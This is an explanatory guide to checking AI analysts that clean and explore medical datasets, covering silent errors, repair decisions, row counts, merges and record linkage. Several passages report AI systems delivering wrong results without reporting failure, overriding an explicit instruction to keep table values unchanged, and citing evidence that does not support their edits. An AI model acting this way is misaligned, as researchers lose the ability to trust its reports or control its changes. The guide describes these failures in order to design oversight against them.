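# Human review of AI-run data analysis in medical research: which steps to check and how

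## What automated exploratory analysis does to a medical dataset

Much medical research uses existing data, such as hospital records, disease registries and health surveys. Before using such data to answer a question, researchers have to check what the dataset contains, look for missing and implausible values, and decide which records belong in the study. They long did this with code they wrote themselves, but can now give the job to an AI analyst, a system built on a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) that writes and runs analysis code from plain-language instructions. A clinician can upload a spreadsheet, ask whether a blood test predicts death, and get tables, a figure and a paragraph of results in a few minutes.

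Exploratory analysis is the first pass over a dataset, in which the code counts rows, finds gaps, odd values and duplicates, and summarises each variable. This pass often changes the file. If the code deletes a row as a duplicate or replaces a blank with an average, every later number is calculated from the altered version.

Software has handled parts of this work for years. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes profiling tools that produced a fixed report on a dataset, and later "AutoML" packages that chose and tuned predictive models but were mostly designed for clean input. A person still had to read the report and prepare the data for the model. AI analysts do both of those steps as well.

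An early example in health research, data-to-paper, took a dataset through 17 steps, from data exploration to a finished manuscript, in about an hour. Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, ran it on a US health survey of 253,680 people and on a record of Twitter contacts between members of Congress. They checked the ten resulting papers by hand and found that eight were sound apart from their wording, while two contained fundamental mistakes. They also had the system reproduce published clinical studies. It succeeded in 80–90% of runs when the goal was simple but failed in 90% when the goal was broad, although two or three one-sentence human comments were enough to make the harder runs succeed. The models it used are several generations old, so the failure rates probably overstate today's problem. However,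 the survey file was already clean, so the system avoided most of the difficulties of working with a raw hospital export.

### The steps from file to written result

An AI analyst usually works through eight steps, of which the first five make up the exploratory analysis.

1. Import: the code opens the file, assigns a type to each column (number, date, text) and prints the first few rows.
2. Row and duplicate checks: it counts rows and looks for repeats, which it may delete.
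3. Missing values: it counts the blanks in each column, then leaves them, drops the rows that contain them or fills them with an estimate.
4. Outliers: it applies a rule to find values far from the rest and may remove them.
5. Distribution summaries: it calculates averages, ranges and the number of patients in each category, and draws charts.
6. Cohort selection: it applies the inclusion and exclusion rules, for example "adults, first admission only". The patients or events that remain are the cohort.
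7. Model: it fits a statistical model, such as a regression of death on a test result.
8. Written result: the language model turns the output into sentences, often with a clinical conclusion.

Each step can involve many operations. In *ClinLens*, a test of AI analysts on hospital records, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 37 operations per task in their reference solutions. The order is not fixed either. Zhou and colleagues describe a loop in which the system acts on the data, receives some output, and uses it to choose its next action. They note that this output is only a partial view of the dataset. A language model normally reads only what the code printed, perhaps five rows and a table of means from 100,000 patient rows, and may decide how to treat a whole column on that basis.

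Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, surveyed 45 systems and found that most focused on exploratory analysis, charts and modelling, while over 90% lacked explicit trust and safety mechanisms. Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2025), in *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, tested one agent on two research questions using simulated data. The agent planned the analysis, wrote and ran the code, and drew the figures, but made errors. It failed completely with some underlying language models.

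### Errors that stop the code and errors that do not

A misspelt column name stops the code, as does a word in a column where the program requires a number. The program prints an error message, and the AI analyst reads it and tries again, losing a little time. A silent error is a mistake that produces a normal-looking result and no error message.

Silent errors are common. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs of an existing data agent, DS-STAR, on three general benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. One system was asked to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in the first list with every entry in the second and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. Few of the benchmark tasks were biomedical, and the runs used a single language model, so the percentage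 does not apply to hospital data, although the pattern seems to.

In *ClinLens*, the strongest combination of model and software finished 86.4% of the tasks and gave the right final answer on 54.0%. It reached the right answer by a fully valid route, with the correct patients, rows and supporting files, on only 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, so these figures describe a stress test rather than routine research. Even so, on roughly a third of the tasks, the run finished normally but gave a wrong answer.

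A flawed analysis can also produce the right final number, either by accident or because the mistake did not affect it. Zhu and colleagues counted 194 correct answers across ten setups with weaker models, but only 83 came from a valid workflow. In 55 of the others, the system chose the wrong set of clinical events and still reached the correct label. A reviewer who only compared the final answer with an expected value would have passed all 55.

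The source of a silent error determines who can find it. In a computing error, the code does not calculate what the analysis called for, such as when it averages the wrong column or joins two tables without matching the patients. *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?* (2026) points out that statistical computations have objectively verifiable answers. Anyone who repeats the calculation independently can therefore catch the mistake, and often another program can too.

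A wrong judgement about what the data mean is harder to catch, because the arithmetic may be correct. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives a clinical example in which the system defines a cohort by visit dates when the question was about diagnosis dates. Rerunning the code produces the same wrong cohort. To notice the error, a person has to know the question and how the hospital fills in its date columns. The data dictionary (the document that explains each variable and code) may explain this, or only the staff may know it.

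Yan and colleagues provide some evidence that automatic checks work better on errors of calculation than on errors of judgement. Their system tests each operation against what earlier steps found in the data, and rejects it or returns a warning if the two conflict. Faulty data transformations affected 3.7% of the results it delivered, compared with 12.4% for DS-STAR. The share with the wrong scope or selection of data was only slightly lower, at 15.6% compared with 17.6%. These categories do not exactly match calculation and judgement, but choosing the right data for a question is mostly a matter of judgement.

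### What the result has to support

The same mistake can ruin one medical claim and leave another intact.

Prevalence is the share of a defined group that has a condition. Like a death rate, it depends on who is counted. If the analysis drops the sickest patients, either figure falls, and careful modelling cannot restore the missing patients. Errors in variables left out of the calculation do not affect the result. For example, wrong ages do not change an overall prevalence unless age determines who belongs to the group.

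An association means that two things go together, such as a high test result and death. It can remain correct despite errors that would make a prevalence wrong. If a laboratory machine reads every sample too high by the same amount, the share of patients above a danger threshold will be wrong, but the patients' order and the difference in average result between those who died and those who lived will stay the same. Errors that depend on both variables are much more likely to distort an association, for instance when test results are missing mainly for patients who had low values and survived.

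A treatment comparison attributes a difference in outcome to the treatment, so it is vulnerable to errors that affect one group more than the other. Suppose 10% of patients die under each of two treatments. If the code misses one death in five in both groups, both rates come out at 8%, and the analysis still correctly finds no difference. If it misses those deaths only under the new treatment, the rates are 8% and 10%, and the new treatment appears to prevent a fifth of deaths although it is no better than the other. The comparison can also go wrong if the analysis uses a blood value from the day after treatment began as the baseline. That value may already reflect the treatment, so using it can hide a real effect or create a false one.

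All of these claims depend on the unit of analysis, which is what one row stands for in the question, such as a patient, an admission, an eye or a test. A question about patients' risk of death generally needs one row per patient, while a question about a ward's workload needs one row per admission. A file with one row per admission can therefore be correct for the workload question and badly wrong for the risk question. The number of rows can differ greatly depending on the unit. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI analyst on eye-hospital data with 7,802 eyes and 118,255 clinic visits.

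Current systems have had particular trouble matching data to the right part of a patient's record. Zhu and colleagues examined 1,010 attempts by the weaker setups in *ClinLens*. The system produced usable files and identified the right patient in 899 attempts, but it also picked out the right admission, intensive-care stay or examination in only 59 of those. Some attempts attached one chest X-ray to several admissions, which changed the population before any statistical analysis began. The breakdown did not include the strongest system, so that system's rate of such mistakes is unknown.

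### Initial data analysis

Statisticians had a procedure for checking data, called initial data analysis, long before language models could write code. *Initial data analysis for longitudinal studies to build a solid foundation* (2024) places it after data retrieval and before the analysis that addresses the research question. Much of the modern guidance comes from the STRATOS initiative, an international group of statisticians who work on methods for observational studies.

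*Ten simple rules for initial data analysis* (Baillie, le Cessie and colleagues, 2022) divides initial data analysis into six phases. The researcher first assembles the metadata, such as units of measurement, codes for missing values, ranges of plausible values, and how and why staff took each measurement. The next phases are cleaning, which finds and corrects errors, and screening, which describes the properties of the cleaned data. The researcher then reports the findings to the team, updates the analysis plan if the findings require it, and documents all of this in the study's paper. Throughout, nobody changes the source data, and every correction is written as code with a reason attached.

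Exploratory analysis is slow, which makes automating it appealing. Baillie and colleagues tell researchers to expect to spend 50% to 80% of their time setting up and understanding the data before the final analyses. Bann and colleagues calculate that one month of avoidable cleaning, repeated across 1,000 papers, uses up 83 years of scientists' time.

In statistics, exploratory data analysis traditionally means searching for new hypotheses, whereas initial data analysis means checking the data while deliberately not addressing the research question. Most of what AI analysts call exploratory analysis is this kind of checking. Statisticians keep the checks separate from the research question because a researcher who can see how each exclusion changes the main result may end up choosing the exclusions that improve it. An AI analyst that goes from import to written conclusion in one session has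 access to the outcome column throughout, so this separation is lost unless the user's instructions require it.

Metadata is the other weak point. Jurtela, Lusa and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Data Analysis for Cancer Registries*, distinguish a value that is missing (expected but absent) from one that is unknown (applicable, but nobody can determine it) and one that does not apply to the patient. All three may appear as an empty cell in a raw file, so their framework for the Slovenian Cancer Registry requires written definitions, including the unit of analysis, before any processing. In a demonstration on 14,538 lung cancer records, they applied 25 predefined rules, excluded 565 records and listed how many each eligibility rule had removed. Much of this runs automatically, but a person still handles complex questions of validity and interprets what the screening finds.

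Later steps depend on the data having been checked. *Regression without regrets* (2024), a guide to preparing data for regression models, lists among its starting assumptions that cleaning is complete and that all variables lie within plausible limits. If an AI analyst moves to modeling too quickly, the data may not meet either assumption.

Few researchers follow the textbook, however, so it would be unfair to judge AI analysts against it. *Hidden analyses* (Huebner, Vach and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 25 observational studies from five leading medical journals. Ten mentioned data cleaning, and eleven reported missing values within patients' records. One paper's description of its cleaning included the sentence "Clinically improbable laboratory values were removed", which could describe a careful review of each value or a single line of code. An AI analyst that cleans a file without explanation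 would not be unusual in this literature, though it can work much faster.

### An invented hospital file

In this invented example, a researcher has a file of emergency admissions and wants to know what share of patients died within 30 days and whether those with higher blood lactate died more often. Lactate builds up in the blood when the body is under severe strain, and doctors use it as a marker of serious illness.

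The file has more rows than patients. Some patients were admitted twice, and the hospital's computer system exported some rows twice, sometimes once before the patient died and once after.

| Invented lactate file | Number |
|---|---:|
| Rows in the file | 1,060 |
| Patients, each with one first admission | 1,000 |
| Re-exported copies of a row | 40 |
| Copied pairs whose earlier row predates the patient's death and still says "alive" | 20 |
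| Readmissions, all of patients who survived | 20 |
| First admissions with a real lactate value | 600 |
| First admissions with lactate entered as 999, meaning "sample spoiled" | 12 |
| First admissions with lactate blank | 388 |
| Patients who died within 30 days | 98 |
| Deaths among the 600 patients with a real lactate value | 90 |
| Deaths among the other 400 patients | 8 |

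## What the AI may change on its own and what it should only flag

Before giving the lactate file to an AI analyst, the researcher has to decide which problems the AI may fix and which it may only report. Some values clearly need changing, such as the 12 lactates of 999, which the code will average as measurements if they stay in the column. A lactate of 18 mmol/L also looks wrong, because the healthy level is under 2, but a patient in severe shock can reach it, and deleting it removes one of the sickest people in the study.

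### Detecting a problem and repairing it

The system can detect a problem by noticing that a value may be wrong, but to repair it, the system also needs the right value, which the file may not contain. A birth year of 2091 is an obvious error, but the true year could be 1991, 2001 or 2019. If the system wrongly changes it to 2001, the file is worse than before, because 2001 looks normal and nobody will check it again. Older cleaning programs have the same weakness. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines built on hand-written rules as prone to introducing new errors while correcting old ones.

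*Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) sorts the possible responses into six classes. They are meant for when nobody has a correct version of the file to compare with, as is usual in medical research. The clinical examples below are invented.

| Decision | When it applies | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe repair | The value is clearly wrong, and documentation or a firm check supports the correction | The data dictionary defines lactate 999 as "sample spoiled", so the code blanks the value and keeps the reason in a new column |
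| Conditional repair | The correction is plausible but rests on an assumption, which the system writes down | One clinic's creatinine results (a kidney test) run from 60 to 110 in a column headed mg/dL, where about 1 is normal. They would fit µmol/L, but nobody recorded the unit |
| Flag only | The value is suspicious, but the evidence does not justify a change | A patient's weight rises from 62 kg to 92 kg in a week |
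| Preserve | The value is unusual but may be real and important | A patient with septic shock has a lactate of 18 |
| Human review | The risk is high or the evidence conflicts | Two copies of one admission disagree about whether the patient died |
| Reject repair | A proposed change lacks support | The code would replace the lactate of 18 with the median only because it is far from the other values |

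Fadlallah allows a repair only if the evidence is sufficient, code can check the rule, and someone can reverse the change. The right class therefore depends on both the value and what the researcher knows about it. Without the dictionary entry, 999 would still be an impossible lactate value, but its meaning would be a guess, so the system should flag it. In a column of platelet counts, 999 could be a real result.

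### A fixed program against a small language model

Fadlallah then tested how well software makes these decisions. The study used three public datasets: credit applications, clinical records and radiation sensor readings. Fadlallah planted 30 to 33 errors in a copy of each, including blanks, impossible values, invalid categories and duplicate rows, and added five unusual but valid values. Seven configurations each processed the original and altered versions of every dataset three times, for a total of 126 runs. Only the runs on altered data could be scored, since nobody knew which values in the originals were wrong.

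One configuration was an ordinary profiling program with fixed rules for blanks, duplicates, data types and ranges. The other six used the language model gpt-oss-20b. The simplest of these received a description of the columns and up to ten sample rows. The later ones added a statistical summary of the whole dataset, checks written in code, reference documents, a ranking of those documents and, in the last version, a policy of leaving uncertain values alone.

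The main score was F1, which combines precision, the share of reported problems that are real, and recall, the share of real problems that the system reports. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. If a file has 30 errors and the system reports 20 problems, 15 of them real, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.60.

The fixed program had the best F1, at 0.561. The best language-model version, which was also the most cautious, reached 0.421. Its reports were more often correct than the fixed program's (average precision 0.885 against 0.687), but it found fewer of the errors (average recall 0.302 against 0.484). Anyone who treated its list as complete would have missed about 70% of the errors on average.

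The simplest language-model version found almost nothing, with an F1 of 0.013. Adding the statistical summary raised F1 to 0.307, and adding the code checks raised it to 0.402. Later additions made little difference. So it makes sense to run an ordinary profiling program first and give its output to the AI analyst.

Repairing errors went much worse than detecting them. Six of the seven configurations never proposed the known correct value for an error that needed correcting, and the seventh did so in under 3% of such repairs. The fixed program usually attempted repairs in appropriate places, but about 6% of its repairs altered values that it should have kept, flagged or passed to a person. The most cautious version avoided damage by making no direct repairs on the altered data. The versions just before it also made no unsafe or unnecessary changes, even without the cautious policy.

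These scores do not carry over to frontier systems, because gpt-oss-20b is a small open model. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. On one set of data-analysis questions, three other small open models got 3% to 5% right, while GPT-5.5 got 47%. The planted errors also suited the fixed program, since simple counts and range checks can find most of them. Fadlallah acknowledges that natural errors may be less regular and harder to see.

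### Larger models on hospital data

A study of larger models had a more favourable result. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Data Cleaning and Feature Engineering*, Babli, Gairola and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all 2024 versions) to write cleaning scripts for three medical datasets. These were MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records from one Boston hospital), eICU (intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals) and NHANES (a US health survey). Each model received the data dictionary, 50 random rows and a description of one task, such as removing duplicates or converting units. Two specialists in clinical data labelled 2,000 records from each dataset as the standard for scoring.

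On MIMIC-IV, the mean F1 over five cleaning tasks was 0.90 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A pipeline of simple rules scored 0.77. All methods scored somewhat lower on the other two datasets, but their ranking stayed the same.

The rules were easy to beat. They filled every gap in a numerical column with that column's median, pulled in extreme values using a standard formula and removed only exact copies of a row, so in the lactate file they would have missed the 20 copied pairs in which one row is marked "alive" and the other records a death. A hospital's own data team would probably write better rules. The meaning of a high score for handling missing values is also unclear, because specialists can judge whether a filling method is reasonable but cannot know what the missing measurements would have been.

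Babli and colleagues also used the cleaned data to predict which patients would die in hospital. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived (0.5 is guesswork). AUROC was 0.761 without cleaning, 0.803 with the simple rules and 0.851 with Claude's scripts. In their discussion they give the gain from no cleaning to the best script as 0.048, but that is the gain over the simple rules, and the gain over no cleaning is 0.090. They do not state whether they ran the scripts before setting the test patients aside. If they did, values filled in for the training patients could carry information from the test patients.

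Even a correct gain in AUROC would not show that the cleaned data give unbiased associations. Suppose an AI analyst fills the 400 missing lactates in the invented file with the median of the 600 real ones. Only 2% of those 400 patients died, compared with 15% of the others. A flexible prediction model can learn that patients with exactly the median value usually survive, which improves its predictions. But a researcher who plots deaths against lactate will see a dip in risk at the median that exists only because doctors mostly skipped the test in less ill patients.

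The scripts also created new variables, such as ratios of two measurements. Reviewers rejected 8 to 16 of the 60 variables each model proposed. Some of the rejected variables combined unrelated organ systems, and others divided by a quantity that made no clinical sense. An AI analyst should therefore propose a new variable with its formula and wait for approval before using it.

### Why the two studies differ

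The F1 scores of 0.42 in one study and 0.90 in the other do not measure the same ability. Fadlallah's language model had to look for any kind of problem and return a list. Babli and colleagues named the problem, supplied a full data dictionary and scored the result of code that could run on every row. Their models were also much larger. The methods the models were compared with differed too. Fadlallah's fixed program checked for the same kinds of error that the study had planted, while Babli's simple rules had to repair data as well as find faults.

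Neither study covers current models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested several newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but on tables without patient data. One table listed US hospitals, with characters in some cells replaced by "x". On the columns for names, addresses and similar details, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 of 1.0 for detecting the damage and 0.88 for repairing it. When the researchers replaced the real names with names made of random syllables, detection fell to 0.73 and repair to 0.16. GPT-6.1-Sol detected less of the damage in that version (0.65) but repaired most of what it found (0.62). All the commercial models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better at normal settings.

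The models did well on real names partly because they drew on outside knowledge of the hospitals, but such knowledge can also do harm. Yang and colleagues assigned false directors to 57 well-known films and told the models to clean the table while leaving correct cells unchanged. The four commercial models each replaced between 39 and 57 of the false names with the real director. When told that the table took priority over outside knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol replaced none, but the other three still replaced 10 to 23 each. Such corrections might be welcome in a film list, but in a medical file the same behavior could replace a hospital's own code or an unusual local practice with the textbook version. The study did not test this.

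Yang and colleagues also found a fault in one of the standard tests behind such scores, so a high F1 means little unless someone has checked the answer key. The key for a table of biomedical articles contained dates that a spreadsheet seemed to have garbled. The researchers compared 44 of the dates with PubMed, the index of medical papers. The supposedly wrong dates in the table had the right year in 42 cases, and the answer key had the wrong year in 43. Of the repairs credited to one cleaning program on this table, 94% reproduced the garbled dates.

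### Setting up the run

The researcher should give the AI analyst read-only access to the raw file and a separate working copy to edit. Corrected values can go in new columns beside the originals, which makes every change easy to see and undo.

The system also needs the data dictionary, including units, codes and plausible ranges, and ideally a few corrected examples. When Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20 corrected rows and the positions of the errors, its repair score on the hospital table with syllable names rose from 0.16 to 0.75. The same help did little for a film table with invented names (0.07) because the input did not contain the missing facts, and more context would not recover a measurement missing from the file either.

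Next come the boundary conditions, a written list of what the system may change, what it may only report and what it must leave alone. For the lactate file, they could read:

- The final table should have one row per patient, for the first admission. Do not delete any rows yet. List the rows that share an admission number and show which fields differ.
- Change lactate 999 to blank and write "sample spoiled" in a new column. Leave blank lactates blank.
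- Do not alter or remove any other lactate value. List those outside the range in the data dictionary.
- Do not change patient numbers, dates or deaths.
- If the file conflicts with general medical knowledge, keep the file's value and report the conflict.
- If a case does not fit these rules, stop and ask.

The ban on removing other lactate values matters because automatic outlier rules often remove the sickest patients.

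The film test showed that models can ignore an explicit instruction, so the researcher should use code to compare the raw and working copies after each run. Any difference that the boundary conditions do not allow is an error, regardless of what the AI analyst reports about its work.

Asking for a script instead of direct edits to the cells also helps. In *TabClean* (2026), a language model writes a cleaning program from a small set of annotated examples, and ordinary code then applies it to the full table without calling the model again. A reviewer can read one program more easily than thousands of separate edits, and can rerun it on the raw file. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on the hospital table, it scored between 0.96 and 1.00 even with invented names. It could use the whole table, where other rows for the same hospital often contained the undamaged value.

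The change log records every row or value the code altered or removed. Each entry needs the row's identifier, the column, the old and new values, the rule and the reason. The script should write these entries as it makes the changes, because a language model that summarises its work afterwards may leave something out. If the log lists 14 changed lactate values and the comparison of the two files finds 15, the researcher knows one change has no recorded reason. The log will also help the researcher follow journals' rules on disclosing the use of AI.

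A reviewer still has to read the AI's reasons for its changes. In Fadlallah's two most elaborate configurations, the AI had to cite evidence for its decisions, but the wording of the decisions barely overlapped with the cited text (about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Shared wording is a crude measure of support, but with overlap this low, a citation in the log does not prove that the source justifies the change.

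### Keeping each run short

When an AI analyst carries out a whole analysis in one long conversation, its accuracy tends to fall as the conversation goes on. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 long sessions built from public data-analysis notebooks, with an average of 33 requests each. None of the six subject areas was medical. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% of the requests correctly, averaged over sessions. Across the models, accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a session than in the first.

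Between 52% and 69% of the failures, depending on the model, came from losing track of earlier work. The most common kind was a correct step that used a wrong result from earlier in the session. The models also struggled to return to a previous version of the analysis. In a medical study, a researcher might ask how the result changes without patients over 85 and then move on. If the system does not put those patients back, every later table leaves them out, and no error message appears. The models also took fewer steps per request as sessions went on, which left fewer steps for checking. Accuracy probably fell partly because later requests were harder, since they had more earlier results to build on.

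Later scores are not much higher. Liao and colleagues (September 2026) report 47.14% for GPT-5.5 on the same test. But the two papers' scores are hard to compare, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 31.97% in the earlier paper and 44.53% in Liao's. Neither paper covers the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test on company data. Its score there rose by 17.0 points when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, and by smaller amounts above that. Using the low setting is a poor way to save money when the work involves patient data.

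As a remedy, Liao and colleagues added a second program that records the current filters, variables and results, checks them by running code, and warns the AI analyst when one is out of date. This raised GPT-5.5's score to 54.12% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 54.05%. Free-form notes did not help DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 43.16% with them. Human analysts interviewed for *AdaLens* (2026) also had trouble inspecting the results that pile up during a long AI-run analysis, and one kept a separate document to record plans and progress.

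Short runs limit how far a mistake can spread, but a restart can also throw away good work. When Xu and colleagues cleared the code's stored results once during each session, it slightly helped sessions that were going badly and clearly hurt those that were going well. The researcher should therefore end each run once there is a checked result to save, such as after the duplicate check and after the decisions on missing values. The next run starts in a new conversation with the checked file, the data dictionary, the boundary conditions and the change log.

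## Row counts, duplicates and repeat visits

The first run should deal with the rows, because a patient who appears twice counts twice in every later table. Before removing any rows, the researcher has to know what one row represents and how many there should be.

### What one row stands for

The lactate file has one row per export of an admission, but the question about deaths needs one row per patient. A script can check whether each row is a separate admission by comparing the number of rows with the number of different admissions. The file has 1,060 rows but only 1,020 admissions, so some admissions appear more than once.

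An AI analyst may skip this test. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research*, Seto (2026) used Claude Desktop with the Sonnet 5 model to study chemicals at heavily polluted sites on a US clean-up list. The government's file had one row for each combination of site, chemical and polluted medium, so a site with benzidine in both soil and groundwater took up two rows. When Seto asked the AI to group sites with similar chemicals, it treated every row as a separate site. It finished the analysis and drew the figures without reporting a problem.

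Seto noticed that the groups did not add up to 181, the number of sites found in an earlier step. That number was reliable because Seto had rerun the earlier code outside the AI system. When instructed, the AI analyst built a table with one row per site and a yes-or-no column for each of 15 chemicals, and the new groups added up to 181.

This is a single case, so it can't show how often the mistake happens, but the same data layout is common in medicine. A laboratory export often has one row per test result, and code that made the same mistake would count a patient with 30 blood tests as 30 patients. Wu and colleagues found a related fault in their eye-hospital test, where the AI analyst over-split survival data (records of the time until an event).

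### Checking the import

After each step, the row count should equal the previous count, plus any rows the step added, minus any it removed. For the import, the previous count is the number of rows the hospital's system exported. The researcher has to get that number from whoever produced the file, because the imported rows alone don't show whether any are missing.

In autumn 2020, England lost track of COVID-19 cases in this way, with no AI involved. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* gave the number as 15,841 between 25 September and 2 October. According to the BBC news article *Excel*, an automatic process copied laboratory results into spreadsheet templates that could hold about 65,000 rows each. Every test took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process left off the rest.

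The agency had reported 50,786 cases for those days, so it had missed almost a quarter of the total. The BBC blamed an old file format. Officials denied that the format was the cause but confirmed that some files had exceeded a size limit. Either way, comparing the number of cases the laboratories sent with the number that reached the central system would have exposed the gap.

Patients still received their own results, but contact tracers received the missing cases late. Researchers disagree about how much harm this did. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, found that infections and deaths rose more in areas with more missing cases. They estimated over 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed the contacts whom patients had named. Tracing took about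 three days longer for the affected cases, but hospital admissions and deaths among their contacts did not clearly differ from those among contacts of unaffected cases. Fetzer and Graeber's comparison can pick up the effects of other differences between areas, while Findlater's method misses infections in people whom no patient named.

Current Excel worksheets can hold just over a million rows, and a large hospital's laboratory export can exceed that. If an imported file has exactly as many rows as the software allows, it is probably incomplete.

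### Merges that multiply rows

A merge joins two tables through a shared column, such as the patient number. If a patient has *a* rows in one table and *b* rows in the other, the merged table has *a* × *b* rows for that patient. A patient with 3 admissions and 40 lactate results therefore has 120 rows, and 80 of them pair a result with the wrong admission. If one table has only one row per patient, the merge cannot add rows to the other.

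*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a merge error in space-weather data. An AI system had to average a measure of magnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly readings and no column names. The code read the first row of data as column names and then merged the files on the wrong columns. It produced a valid table that was 260 times too long, and no error message appeared.

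The system also included a monitor, a program that applied fixed rules after each step without calling the language model. One rule warned when a table grew at least fivefold, and it caught the faulty merge on a sample of 100 rows. The share of blanks in the linking column had also risen by 45 percentage points, which triggered a second warning. The system corrected the merge on its next attempt. Khurana's tests of individual components covered only plan reviews and code retries, so they do not show how often the monitor helps.

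The monitor's limits are too loose for a medical study. It warns about lost rows only when a step removes at least 30% of them, so England's missing cases would not have triggered it. Khurana tuned the limits on 30 practice tasks to work on unfamiliar data, but a researcher who knows the file can require an exact row count. For example, adding each patient's age to a table of 1,020 admissions must return 1,020 rows.

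The row count after a merge can be exactly as expected even when two errors have cancelled out. If a merge drops 50 patients who have no match and duplicates 50 others, 1,000 rows go in and 1,000 come out. The script should also count the distinct patients and the deaths before and after each merge, and list the unmatched rows from both tables.

### Deciding which rows describe the same event

Exact matching treats two rows as copies only if every field agrees. It misses a copy if one field changed between exports, for instance because the patient died. In a table with few columns, it can also delete real events. Two blood pressure readings of 120/80 on the same day look identical if the table does not record the time.

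Matching records on chosen fields can find copies whose other fields have changed. How well this works depends on how precisely the chosen fields identify a person or an event. In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) linked two rounds of an Italian household survey on sex, birth year, region, marital status and education. About 6,500 people had taken part in both rounds. Requiring all five fields to agree produced 18,000 pairs, of which 14,000 joined records from different people.

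Fuzzy matching accepts small differences, such as two spellings of a name. The Fellegi–Sunter method, a common version in US health care, gives each pair of rows a score. For each field, *m* is the chance of agreement when both rows belong to the same person, and *u* is the chance when they belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative.

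If *m* is 0.98 and *u* is 0.5 for sex, agreement on sex adds about 1 point. If *m* is 0.95 and *u* is 1 in 25,000 for the full date of birth, agreement on that date adds about 14.5 points. The code merges high-scoring pairs and keeps low-scoring pairs separate. A person should decide the ones in between.

Guyana's national HIV programme combined these approaches when it cleaned its patient registry. *Strengthening human immunodeficiency virus surveillance through systematic data cleaning* (Jagnarine and Chalmers, 2026) reports that the team first looked for identical identifiers and combinations of personal details, then for names that sounded alike. Staff never treated a similar name alone as proof of a duplicate, and they reviewed possible duplicates by hand before removing any. For each record they reviewed, they kept the original, the evidence and the decision.

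The team found 401 duplicates among 12,824 records, which left 12,423. It then excluded 1,308 people who had died and 454 who had moved away, leaving 10,661. The 7,268 patients in active care made up 56.7% of the original records but 68.2% of the final ones, although nobody's treatment had changed. Removing the duplicates raised the share only to 58.5%, and the exclusions accounted for the rest of the increase. No second reviewer independently checked the decisions, so the number of mistaken matches is unknown.

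### False merges and missed duplicates

A false merge combines rows from different people or events, while a missed duplicate leaves two rows for the same person or event. Within a single file, false merges make the row count too low and can attach one patient's lactate result to another patient's death. Missed duplicates make the count too high and make estimates look more precise than they are, because the model counts each copy as a new patient.

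Matching errors have different effects when the researcher links two files, such as a hospital file and a death register. A false link can record a living patient as dead, and a missed link can leave a dead patient marked as alive. If the study includes only people found in both files, false links make it too large and missed links make it too small.

False links also tend to hide associations, because they pair one person's measurements with someone else's outcome. Robach and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial outcome to the Italian survey. A regression explained 98% of the variation in the outcome when they used a linkage method with an estimated 9% of false links, but 1% when they used a method with an estimated 75%.

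Missed links can distort a treatment comparison even when false links are rare. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of linkage level on inferences from big data analyses*, linked the records of 916,854 Korean cancer patients to insurance claims in two ways. Linking on name, date of birth and sex missed 28.7% of the patients and falsely matched only 0.2%. Linking on the national registration number missed 0.3%.

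Most simple descriptions of the patients hardly changed, but some treatment results did. For cervical cancer, the estimated fracture rate after radiotherapy was 2.62 times the rate without it (the hazard ratio) using the weaker linkage, and 1.80 times using the better one. Both estimates were imprecise because the group was fairly small. In prostate cancer, the weaker linkage exaggerated the fracture risk from hormone treatment at one stage of the disease and understated it at another, so no single correction would have fixed both.

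Linkage can also work less well for some social groups. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a Fellegi–Sunter method on four Indiana databases, using 62,000 pairs of records that human reviewers had already classified as matches or non-matches. Across age groups and databases, the method found between 70% and 97% of the true matches. The lowest figure for race is 85% in the abstract but 58% in the results section.

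Many of the clear differences were between databases. The method did worse on newborn screening records than on a statewide hospital database for Asian, Black and white patients. It did worst where personal details were missing or inconsistent. The figures for each ethnic group included a pair of records only if both listed the same ethnicity, which left out about half the pairs from the statewide database. This excluded the patients with the poorest records, so the real gaps between groups may be larger.

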